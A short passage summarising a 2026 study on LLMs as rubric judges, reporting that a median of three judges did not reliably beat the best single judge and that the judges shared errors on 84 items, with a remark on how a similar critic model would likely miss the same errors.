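*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports a similar result for scoring with rubrics. The median of three LLM judges never reliably beat the most accurate single judge, even at high reasoning effort. On 84 items where a separate decision model was confident and wrong, the median of the three LLMs at medium and high effort gave the same wrong answer every time. Either all of these judges tend to make the same mistakes or some of the labels are wrong. A critic built on a similar model would probably miss the same errors, unless it could run a test or consult a source that the judges hadn't seen.
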